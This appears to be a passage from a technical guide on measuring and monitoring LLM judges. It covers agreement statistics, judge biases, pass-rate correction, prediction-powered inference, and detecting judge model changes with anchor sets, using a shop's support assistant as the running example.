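Discussion can improve the labels in steps 3 and 4. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair 53% of the time. Afterwards, the figure was 68% for preferences held with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

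Baig and colleagues then kept only proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 comparisons with an estimated 77% agreement. That makes sense for a benchmark, but the shop should keep unclear replies in its test set. A judge tested only on clear cases will look better than it is, because customers will keep producing unclear ones.

Bad replies are usually scarcer than good ones. If the 200 test traces include 40 bad replies and the judge marks 32 of them as bad, its specificity is 80%, plus or minus 12 points. If 90% of replies in live traffic are good, the team would have to label about 400 random replies to find 40 bad ones.

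### Cohen's kappa and the judge that passes everything

When most replies are good, a useless judge can agree with people most of the time. If 90% of live replies are good, a program that passes everything agrees with people on 90% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept their own pass rate but chose which replies to pass at random. Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. On live traffic, people pass 90% of replies and the judge passes 83%, so chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.83 + 0.10 × 0.17, or 76.4%. The test set in the table is harder, and only 60% of its replies are good.

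| | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that passes everything, live traffic | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Shop's judge, live traffic | 89% | 76.4% | 0.53 |
| Shop's judge, test set | 86% | 52.4% | 0.71 |

The useless program has higher raw agreement than the judge on live traffic. Kappa correctly ranks the judge higher, but the judge's kappa falls from 0.71 on the test set to 0.53 on live traffic, even though it makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both. A team that required a kappa of 0.6 everywhere would accept the judge before release and reject it afterwards for no good reason. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the pass rate in this way, so the team should report them alongside kappa.

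### Position, length and self-preference

Some judge errors are common enough to test for directly. For example, Zheng and colleagues found that a judge's verdict can depend on the order of the two replies. The shop can run each comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict changes.

Length can also bias a judge. In another 2023 test, Zheng and colleagues had judges compare answers with longer copies that repeated the items of a list in different words. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded copy in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%. The test used only 23 answers, and both models are now old. The shop can check its own judge by adding two sentences that add no information to each of 50 replies and scoring them again, which should not change any verdict on the return window.

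Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

Suppose a team switches its assistant to the model it already uses as a judge, and the pass rate rises by four points. The replies may be better, or the judge may score its own model's replies too generously. To find out, the team should have people label some replies from both the old and new assistants, then compare the judge's mistakes on each set.

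### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

A judge can also rank outputs in roughly the right order and still score them far too strictly. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models from four developers score 2,377 student essays three times each. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam scored from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were in English, and two trained people had scored each one.

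On the Portuguese essays, the correlation between each of the 12 judges' scores and the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so a team choosing by correlation would have seen little difference between the judges. But their average scores differed by up to 219 points. Meta's Llama 3.3, the most lenient, scored 30 points above the human average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest, scored 189 points below it. Correlation doesn't measure this difference, because subtracting 189 points from every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

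On the English essays, the two trained people's average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the strictest and most lenient model judges differed by 15–33%. Eleven judges (one model became unavailable partway through the study) will naturally spread out more than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large as the people's.

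Strictness does the most damage when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 on the Portuguese essays, 56% of all the essays were passed by people but failed by Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then measured the judge's average offset on 100 human-scored essays and subtracted it from the judge's scores for other essays. This reduced wrong fails to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%, so the judge still misclassified about a quarter of the essays.

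Calibration had the same limit across all 12 judges. Their typical error was 191 points without calibration, 167 after calibration on 10 essays, 162 on 30 and 160 on 100. Fitting a straight line instead of a single offset reduced it to 154. The remaining error is disagreement about particular essays. On two of the four sets of English essays, the judges were also relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones, which a single offset cannot correct.

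Repeated calls made the scores steadier but no more accurate. By the study's standard, nine judges were consistent with one call and the other three needed two. Yet the best judge came closer to the human scores than the two trained people came to each other on only one of the four English sets. If a judge scores 189 points too low, averaging ten of its scores makes the result more stable but does not remove that error.

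Changing the judge model changed the scores in all five version comparisons. "Agreement" in the table is a form of kappa for ordered scales, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

| Old and new judge | Change in average score, out of 1,000 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | Fell slightly |
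| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | No clear change |

A school that upgraded from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its pupils' writing apparently collapse overnight. Sunkavalli had expected such updates to shift strictness while agreement stayed flat, but agreement moved too in four of the five cases. (Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have caught all but the Opus change.)

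The study also tested the advice to score one quality at a time. When six of the cheaper judges scored each of the five writing skills in a separate call, the unexplained correlation between a judge's sub-scores roughly halved. This supports Langfuse's warning against using a single judge to score accuracy, tone and completeness together.

These figures don't transfer directly to a support assistant. The Portuguese reference scores came from essay-correction websites, and no second rater checked them. The judges could write only 100 tokens, too few to reason before scoring. Grading an essay also leaves much more room for opinion than checking whether an answer gives the right return window. But the shop would be wise to assume its judge has some offset until human labels show otherwise.

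### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's mistakes

A pass/fail judge can be too strict or too lenient as well, and the team can calculate how this distorts the pass rate. Let p be the true share of good replies, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The judge passes a share Se of the good replies, and wrongly passes a share 1 − Sp of the bad ones. The pass rate the team sees, q, is therefore:

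q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms in p gives q = p × (Se + Sp − 1) + 1 − Sp. Solving for p gives the corrected pass rate:

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

The table applies this to the shop's judge, with Se at 0.90 and Sp at 0.80.

| | True pass rate | Good replies passed | Bad replies passed | Pass rate the judge reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 60% | 54% of all replies | 8% of all replies | 62% |
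| Live traffic | 90% | 81% of all replies | 2% of all replies | 83% |

The true gap is 30 points, but the gap measured with the judge is 21. Even though the team used the same scorer in both places, any difference in p is multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.7 here. The formula recovers the true rates: (0.83 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.7 = 0.90, and (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.7 = 0.60.

The correction comes at a price. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that most evaluations give the judge's pass rate with no confidence interval at all, and calls for one that covers uncertainty in both the scored replies and the human-labeled ones. A standard approximation for the margin of error is:

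margin = 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/g + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/b) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Here n is the number of replies the judge scored, and g and b are the numbers of good and bad replies among those people labeled. Suppose the judge scores 5,000 live replies and people label 200 others, of which 180 are good and 20 are bad. The uncorrected estimate of 83% has a margin of error of one point, and the corrected estimate of 90% has a margin of six. The uncorrected estimate looks more precise, but it is seven points below the true figure.

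### When the test set's error rates don't apply

The formula works only if Se and Sp hold for the replies the judge is now scoring. In the earlier example, the judge had no reference answers in production and passed 91.5% of live replies, when the true rate was 90%. Correcting that figure with the test set's error rates (Se 0.95, Sp 0.80) gives (0.915 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.75, or about 95%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure.

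The judge's error rates can differ between the test set and live traffic even when it receives the same evidence in both. Test cases often come from past bugs that the team has tuned the judge to catch, while new live failures may be subtler. Long conversations or unfamiliar products may also lead the judge to fail more good replies. The same problem arises when a team compares two versions of its product. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that using one set of error rates for several models needs justification and can't be the default. It recommends comparing Se + Sp − 1 for each model and treating a clear difference as a strong warning. The shop can make the same comparison between its test set and live traffic.

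The correction sometimes gives an impossible result. If the judge passed 94% of live replies, the shop's original figures would give a corrected pass rate of 106%. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 should pass at most 90% of a large sample, so its sensitivity on live replies must be higher than 0.90.

On live traffic, it is most important to estimate sensitivity accurately. When 90% of replies are good, a one-point error in sensitivity changes the corrected pass rate by about 1.3 points, while a one-point error in specificity changes it by only 0.14. Fortunately, sensitivity is estimated from good replies, which are easy to find and label. Specificity still matters just as much as before for catching individual bad replies.

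### Combining many judge scores with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating Se and Sp altogether. People label a random sample of live replies, the judge scores those and thousands of others, and the team adjusts the human pass rate by the difference between the judge's two pass rates:

estimate = human pass rate on labeled replies + w × (judge's pass rate on the other replies − judge's pass rate on labeled replies)

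In the original 2023 version, the weight w is 1. Suppose people pass 180 of 200 labeled replies (90%), and the judge passes 166 of them (83%) but 81% of 5,000 other replies. The labeled replies were probably a little better than average, so the estimate falls from 90% to 88%. The judge can be too strict or too lenient without biasing the result, because its average error affects both of its pass rates and cancels out.

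It may still add noise. The table shows approximate margins of error for the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, using 200 labeled replies and 5,000 unlabeled ones. The margins for prediction-powered inference (PPI) with a weight of 1 come from the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

| Method | 60% of replies good | 90% of replies good |
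|---|---|---|
| Corrected pass rate | ±7.1 points | ±6.3 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 | ±4.2 |
| PPI with a weight of 1 | ±5.4 | ±4.6 |
| PPI with the best weight | ±4.9 | ±3.5 |

If the team already has a random sample of labeled live replies, the corrected pass rate is a worse estimate than the pass rate from those labels alone. The correction is useful mainly when the labels come from elsewhere, such as last month's traffic or a sample with extra failures, and the team has reason to think the judge's error rates also apply to current live replies.

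When 90% of replies are good, PPI with a weight of 1 also does slightly worse than the labels alone, because the judge disagrees with people on 11% of replies and its mistakes add more noise than its extra scores remove. A later version, PPI++, addresses this by choosing the weight from the data, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains. Here the best weight is about 0.43, which makes 200 labels as informative as roughly 286. In the example above, that weight would lower the estimate from 90% to 89%.

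Another option is to discard the judge's least reliable scores. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose between chatbot answers in about 55,000 comparisons that people had also judged, and agreed with them on 68%. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict where GPT-5.2 and people would agree, so that they could rely on GPT-5.2's labels for those comparisons.

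Most PPI methods assume that the team decides which replies to label without looking at earlier results. If reviewers spend Tuesday labeling replies about kettles because Monday's were bad, the formula above no longer holds. The team then needs either a newer method for adaptive sampling or some labels reserved for a purely random sample.

### What to report with a judge's pass rate

The 2025 and 2026 guidance is largely consistent on what to report with a pass rate. A team should state whether and how it corrected the figure, where the human labels came from, and how many there were. It should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity, each with its own interval, and state which sources of uncertainty the pass rate's interval covers.

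For the example above, the shop might write:

```
The judge passed 81% of 5,000 randomly sampled live replies.
Estimated share of good replies: 89%, margin 3.5 points
(PPI with a tuned weight, 200 random live replies labeled by staff).
Sensitivity 0.90 (interval 0.85 to 0.94, from 180 good replies).
Specificity 0.80 (interval 0.58 to 0.92, from 20 bad replies).
The margin covers the choice of replies, not repeated judge runs.
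```

The wide interval for specificity is probably the most useful result for someone who wants to rely on the judge to catch mistakes. The judge may miss anywhere from 8% to 42% of bad replies, and the shop can't narrow that range without labeling more failures.

### When people disagree about the right label

All of these calculations treat the human label as the truth. That is reasonable for a return window, because the policy and the delivery date settle the answer. It is harder to justify for the refund rule. Suppose the assistant tells the kettle customer, before looking up the order, "Refunds for faulty kettles usually arrive within five days." Six of ten staff call this a promise and four call it general information.

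The team should try a clearer criterion before it blames the staff or the judge. If it counted any sentence giving a date for a refund as a promise, the ten would probably agree with one another. The returns manager could also rule on such cases. The scorer would then be valid if it applied the manager's rule, and other people's opinions would matter only as evidence that the rule is unclear.

No rewording will make everyone agree on qualities such as helpfulness or tone, so the fair comparison for a judge is how often people agree with each other. In Baig and colleagues' test, people reached an estimated 77%, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, with a margin of about ten points. Most of the models tested were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest on general tests of agents.

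Measuring agreement against a majority vote can also overstate how well a judge matches people. If six of ten staff would fail each of 100 borderline replies, a judge that fails all 100 matches the majority every time but disagrees with four of the staff on every reply. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) addresses this problem using measures such as KL divergence, which compares the distribution of people's ratings with the judge's and is zero when the two match. A judge could match the staff by giving each borderline reply a 60% chance of failing. Running an ordinary judge ten times and counting its verdicts is a poor substitute, because much of the variation between runs comes from the model's randomness setting, which is unrelated to how people differ.

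The shop's choice between these depends on how it will use the score. To decide whether to block a release, it needs one rule and a judge that applies it. To estimate how many customers will think they have been promised money, it should ask customers instead of staff. For this estimate, a judge that predicts 60% is more valid than one that always sides with the majority. If the disagreement persists and neither purpose applies, the team can let reviewers mark both verdicts as acceptable and count the judge as wrong only when it gives a verdict that nobody would defend.

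## Detecting a change in the judge model

A judge's sensitivity and specificity describe one model at the time of the test. Suppose the shop tests its return-window judge in October. In December the provider replaces the model, and the judge starts marking correct replies as failures when they give the deadline as a date. The live pass rate drops by eight points, although nobody has changed the assistant, the judge's prompt or the threshold. Scores shifted in all five version changes in Sunkavalli's essay study, so the shop should expect a shift like this eventually.

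If the team knows about a change in advance, it can run both models on the same replies before it switches. Unannounced changes are harder to handle, because a falling score looks the same whether the assistant has got worse or the judge has got stricter.

### How a judge changes when its prompt doesn't

Many model names are aliases, which the provider can point at a new model at any time. In its *Changelog* (2026), OpenAI lists a November 24 update to the model behind "chat-latest" and says more will follow regularly. The timing is hard to predict. In a forum thread, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, one user complained that "gpt-4o" still didn't point to a version released six months earlier.

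A team can avoid this by pinning the model to a dated version, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in the same thread, the company doesn't change a pinned model in ways that affect its outputs.

But pinned versions expire. *Clarification needed*, another forum post, quotes a notice that OpenAI will shut down that version of GPT-5 mini on December 10, 2026, 16 months after the date in its name. The user, who runs it in production, asks whether the undated name will keep working. If it does, deleting the date would keep a scorer running, but with a different model. OpenAI emails affected customers before it retires a model, and its model list has an optional shutdown date that code can check. The team should compare the old and new judges as soon as the notice arrives, because it can't run the old one after the shutdown.

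A new model may also not work with the old settings. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had to drop their randomness settings for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because OpenAI's service did not accept them. One DeepSeek model used up its output limit on reasoning before it gave a score, so they raised the limit. A shop that limits its judge to 200 tokens could find after an upgrade that many of the judge's replies contain no verdict.

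### What pinning can't prevent

The company that hosts a model can change the software or hardware it runs on, or compress the model to save money, without changing its name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's responses worse for weeks before anyone found them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

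In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (each a model as served by one company) for more than four months to find out how often hosted models change. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the response. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because servers process requests in batches and each request can affect the others. The researchers therefore compared averages over 24 requests.

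They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is some evidence that pinning works there. No provider confirmed a particular change, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

The 2026 paper describes a method that needs only the output text. It looks for prompts where two first tokens are almost equally likely, so even a small change to the model makes one of them disappear from the output. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. Together AI's public log confirmed one of these changes, showing that it had redirected requests for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice the size. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents a year per endpoint.

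Any team could run such a check at that price, but it doesn't show whether the judge's verdicts have changed. If the check detects a change, a team can score some known examples again to find out. A team could also run an open model on its own servers, which prevents unannounced changes but adds work.

### The same proposals under old and new judges

Zhang and Yang tested how upgrading a judge model affects its scores. They used 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, along with human reviewers' scores and lists of weaknesses. The old and new versions of three open models scored the same proposals with the same prompt. Forty-eight of the proposals served as anchors, which are fixed examples for checking a judge. Twelve anchors were sound, 12 were flawed and 24 were ordinary.

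The table shows how much the average score changed, in standard deviations, for the proposals outside the anchor set. "Separation" is the distance between the average scores of the sound and flawed anchors, also in standard deviations.

| Old and new judge | Change in average score | Separation | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 higher | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% |
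| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 lower (could be chance) | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% |

A team can't tell from the version number whether a new judge will be stricter or more lenient, although newer judges are commonly assumed to be stricter. Qwen became more lenient. In two later tests on the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's larger V4 model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than the smaller one.

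Gemma's scores changed little on average, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. It also ranked the proposals more like the human reviewers than any of the other five open judges did, so the upgrade improved the judge but still made old and new scores hard to compare.

The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it wrote a specific explanation for each one. When Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without giving a score, its lists distinguished sound from flawed anchors better than the old version's did. The problem was therefore in converting its assessments into scores. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly fixed this, and the same model used a normal range of scores when it reviewed code. A team that relied on someone else's test of the model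 could therefore easily miss such a failure.

Some of the 59% change in Mistral's top 30% is noise. Rerunning the old version changed 38% of its top 30%. The new version also produced so many ties that the order often depended on how the researchers broke them. Switching versions changed more of the top 30% than rerunning the same judges did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

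Zhang and Yang also tested whether the two versions disagreed because they had different information. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal, but the gap between the versions' scores barely narrowed. Irrelevant facts had at least as much effect. The lists covered few of the weaknesses that reviewers had found, so fuller lists might narrow the gap more. Still, the shop shouldn't assume that two judges will agree just because both have the returns policy.

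### Shifted scale, changed order and lost resolution

Zhang and Yang explain these results with a simple model of a judge:

score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

Each z is the judge's assessment of one quality, such as correctness, and each w is the weight it gives that quality. The offset b makes the judge stricter or more lenient overall, and g turns the total into the final score.

If only b changes, the scale shifts but the order of the outputs stays the same. The team can calibrate by using the anchors to work out a conversion from old scores to new ones. Qwen's change was mostly of this kind.

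If the new judge weights the criteria differently, some outputs change rank, as they did with Gemma. For example, the old judge might give correctness 70% of the weight and clarity 30%, while the new one weights them equally.

| Reply | Correctness | Clarity | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| C | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Reply A scored higher than reply B under the old judge but scores lower under the new one. Replies A and C had the same score under the old judge but have different scores under the new one, so no conversion from the old score can be right for both. To compare old outputs with new ones, the team has to rescore the old outputs with the new judge or keep using the old judge.

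If g becomes nearly flat, as with Mistral, almost every output gets the same score, and calibration can't recover the lost differences. The team shouldn't use the new judge with that prompt.

Calibration sometimes helps little, even where it is the recommended remedy. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight-line conversion on 40 anchors and used it to predict the new scores of other proposals. The average error fell only from 0.83 points to 0.81 for Qwen, and rose from 1.01 to 1.20 for Gemma. Calibration was more useful for pass/fail decisions by the two GPT versions, reducing disagreement from 33% of proposals to 19%.

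### A check of about 200 calls

Before switching judges, a team can run both versions on a set of anchors and check for the three failures in this order.

| Failure | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost resolution | More than half of the new scores are identical, or the separation is below 0.30 | Don't use the new judge |
| Changed order | The two versions' rankings agree less than two runs of either version do | Score old outputs again or keep the old judge |
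| Shifted scale | The versions disagree on pass or fail for more than 10% of anchors | Calibrate |

The order matters because a judge that gives everything the same score can be mistaken for one whose scale has shifted. Mistral's higher average could have led a team to calibrate a judge that no longer distinguished good work from bad.

Zhang and Yang estimate that the check takes about 200 calls. For example, scoring 48 anchors twice with each version takes 192 calls, or about 30 cents at the $0.00156 per call used earlier. About 24 anchors were enough for judges that worked normally, as long as the set included both sound and flawed examples. When the researchers picked sets of eight anchors at random, they couldn't calculate the separation for 62% of the sets.

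They chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, then applied them unchanged to the GPT and DeepSeek pairs. The check recommended calibration for both, and a closer look at the scores supported this. But the GPT versions disagreed on 12.5% of anchors, compared with 33% of a larger set of proposals, so a result near a threshold needs a bigger sample.

The shop's pass/fail judge needs a slightly different check because it should pass most live replies, which makes identical verdicts normal. The shop can run both versions of the judge on equal numbers of good and bad anchors and compare their sensitivity and specificity. A judge that has lost resolution will pass or fail nearly everything, so one of these figures will fall close to zero. The shop can't subtract an offset from a yes/no verdict. It can use the new judge's error rates to correct the overall pass rate, but it has to edit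 the prompt to change individual verdicts.

### Upgrades that don't improve accuracy

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), Yang, Hou and Yang tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax on three sets of human-labeled comparisons. They checked whether accuracy changed from each size or release to the next.

Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters) to the next (4 billion) made a clear difference. It raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons and helped on one of the other two sets. None of the MiniMax upgrades produced a statistically significant change, and the largest difference was 2.2 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two answers still changed 14.7% of the latest MiniMax release's verdicts.

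Two judges with the same accuracy can still give different verdicts. If each is right on 90% of replies but they make mistakes on different ones, they disagree on 20% of replies. A team that looked only at accuracy would not notice that a fifth of its verdicts had changed.

The code that reads a judge's output can also cause a false change in scores. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, two judges debated before giving a verdict, and accuracy appeared to rise by up to 32 points. But the program counted any unreadable verdict in the opening round as a vote for answer A and didn't record how often this happened, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate. The shop could have the same problem if a new judge writes "Verdict: pass" where the old one wrote "pass". The shop should count unreadable verdicts separately for each version.

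### Did the assistant or the judge change?

When nobody has announced a change, the team first has to notice one. Li's method in *Who Drifted* runs two monitors side by side. One looks for falling scores on live outputs, and the other checks the judge against an anchor set. These anchors are fixed outputs with fixed human grades. The anchor monitor works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, people grade the anchors, and the judge scores all of them. Human grades and judge scores both run from 0 to 1.
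2. For each anchor, the program calculates the gap between the two and rescales it to run from 0 to 1: g = (judge's score − human grade + 1) ÷ 2. The average of g across all anchors is the baseline, q.
3. During monitoring, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor for every five live items.
4. The program keeps a running measure of evidence that the judge has become harsher. It starts at 1, and each new anchor multiplies it by 1 + λ(q − g), where λ is the size of a bet.
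5. The program keeps a similar measure for a more lenient judge, using g − q instead. It raises an alarm when either measure reaches 2R/α.

The baseline accounts for a judge that was already stricter or more lenient than the human graders, so only a change in the usual gap between its scores and theirs counts. A decline in the assistant's quality can't affect the anchors, because their outputs and human grades are fixed.

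The evidence works like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the judge has become harsher. If the judge hasn't changed, the game is fair, and the chance of turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20, however long the game lasts and however often anyone checks the total. The program must choose each λ using only earlier anchors. It must also keep λ at or below 1/(1 − q) for the bet on a harsher judge and 1/q for the bet on a more lenient one, so that the evidence can't become negative.

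The alarm threshold is 2R ÷ α, where R is the number of qualities that the judge scores and α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. The 2 is there because each quality has two bets. With one quality and α at 10%, the threshold is 2 ÷ 0.1, or 20. Each bet has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the two together have at most a 10% chance. With five qualities and the same α, the threshold rises to 100.

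### An example without noise

Suppose the judge scores one quality, and its scores suddenly drop by 0.10 on every anchor. The rescaled gap falls by 0.05, because step 2 divides by 2. If λ is fixed at 1.5, each anchor multiplies the evidence by 1 + 1.5 × 0.05 = 1.075.

| Anchors scored | Live items | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 50 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 100 | 4.2 |
| 30 | 150 | 8.8 |
| 41 | 205 | 19.4 |
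| 42 | 210 | 20.9 |

The evidence passes 20 after 42 anchors, or 210 live items. If the judge became only 0.05 harsher, reaching that level would take 82 anchors, or 410 live items.

Real verdicts are noisier. Suppose the shop's pass/fail judge used to agree with people on every anchor, so the baseline is 0.5, but now wrongly fails one anchor in ten, which again lowers the average score by 0.10. Each wrong verdict multiplies the evidence by 1.75, and the correct ones leave it unchanged. The judge has to make six such mistakes before the evidence passes 20, which takes 60 anchors on average, or 300 live items. In practice it would take longer, because the best bet isn't known at the start.

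### Waiting before blaming the assistant

A harsher judge also lowers the scores of live outputs, so the monitor for the assistant may raise an alarm too. If that alarm comes first, the team could roll back an assistant that works well. Li's remedy is a guard window, in which the team waits for W more live items after an alarm about the assistant. If the anchor monitor has raised an alarm by the end of the window, the program attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise it attributes the change to the assistant.

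In one of Li's test runs, the judge changed at item 300 and the anchor monitor raised its alarm at item 735. Suppose the other monitor had raised an alarm at item 500. With a window of 50 items, the program would have attributed that alarm to the assistant at item 550. With a window of 300 items, it would have waited until item 800 and correctly attributed the alarm to the judge.

A longer window delays the response to a real problem with the assistant, but it doesn't raise the limit on false alarms about the judge. If both have changed, the program reports only the change in the judge, since the team can't trust the live scores until it has dealt with that change. The team then has to check the assistant again.

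### How well the anchor monitor worked

Li tested the method on assistant responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset and summaries from the TL;DR dataset. Each run had 1,200 items, with a change at item 300, and the full setup used 200 anchors.

In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. It was slightly more lenient, raising average scores by at most 0.07. The anchor monitor detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR, typically after about 500 to 550 items, or nearly half a run. The program never attributed the change to the assistant, but this test made that error easy to avoid, because the other monitor checks only for falling scores and a lenient judge raises them.

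The stricter scoring prompt described earlier was a harder test because it made live scores fall. On HelpSteer2, the program wrongly attributed the drop to the assistant alone in 29 of 120 runs with a guard window of 50, and in 10 with a window of 300. On TL;DR, where the prompt lowered scores more, the larger window reduced these errors from five to none.

With too few anchors, the method can miss a change in the judge or attribute it to the assistant. Li tried 50 anchors, with the judge scoring one for every 20 live items, and the monitor detected the Gemini change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, the monitor wrongly attributed the fall to the assistant in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR.

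The repeated statistical test described earlier, a z-test, did much worse at avoiding false alarms.

| Method | False alarms when nothing changed (HelpSteer2 / TL;DR) | Gemini change detected (HelpSteer2 / TL;DR) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor monitor | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% |
| Repeated z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley test | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% |

The 97% seems to exclude runs in which the alarm came before the change. The Page–Hinkley test, an older method for detecting changes over time, avoided most false alarms after Li calibrated it on unchanged data, but missed most of the small changes.

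The full setup cost about 64% as much as running the strong judge on every live item. Scoring every item with a cheap judge accounted for 12.5 percentage points of that. The strong judge scored a 30% sample, and the anchors added 20 points. A version that cost 21% of the same baseline missed most real declines in the assistant.

The shop wouldn't need to copy the rate of one anchor for every five replies, which at a million replies a day would mean 200,000 anchor calls, or $312. Detection speed depends on how many anchors the judge has scored, so 200 a day, for 31 cents, would catch the noise-free change above in about five hours. At that rate, the shop would need a guard window of perhaps a day, because a monitor scoring 5,000 live replies a day could raise its alarm well before the anchors do.

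### Measuring the damage after an alarm

Once the anchors show that the judge has changed, the shop can rescore old live replies, as it did when it revised a criterion, to estimate how much of the fall came from the judge. It saved 400 random replies in October, and 368 of them passed at the time.

| Random sample | Judge in October | Judge in December |
|---|---|---|
| October, 400 replies | 368 pass (92%) | 340 pass (85%) |
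| December, 400 replies | Not available | 336 pass (84%) |

The pass rate appears to have fallen from 92% to 84%. But the current judge passes only 85% of the October replies, so about seven of the eight points come from the change in the judge. The remaining point could easily be chance. This comparison works even if the provider has retired the old model, because the shop has stored the old model's verdicts.

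The comparison doesn't show which judge is right. The new one may be too strict, or it may be catching wrong return windows that the old one missed. People should read the replies whose verdicts changed before anyone edits the prompt to bring the pass rate back to 92%.

### What a stable anchor score can't show

A judge can score the anchors exactly as before and still become less accurate on live replies. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026; a different Li) tested judges on 35 coding agents whose work could also be checked with software tests. On the same tasks, judges wrongly accepted more failed solutions from the more capable agents. A fixed anchor set would miss this because it contains none of the new agents' mistakes.

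Suppose the shop's assistant gives good replies 90% of the time both before and after an upgrade. The judge passes 95% of the good replies from both versions. It passes 10% of the old version's bad replies but 30% of the new one's, because the new mistakes sound more convincing. The reported pass rate rises from 86.5% to 88.5%, although the assistant is no better. As in the earlier example, correcting the new figure with the judge's old error rates moves it further from the true 90%, to 92.4%.

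The coding study found the same problem on a larger scale. Reusing error rates from the previous agent version raised the average error when comparing two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points, partly because the correction also magnifies noise. The study recommends having people or tests grade current outputs from both versions.

Changes in traffic cause a similar problem. If the anchors contain no gift returns, for example, they can't reveal the kind of judge drift that Kleinkop and colleagues studied. Even if they contain some, a change that affects only those cases may be too diluted to raise an alarm. The shop could monitor gift returns separately, but it would need more anchors.

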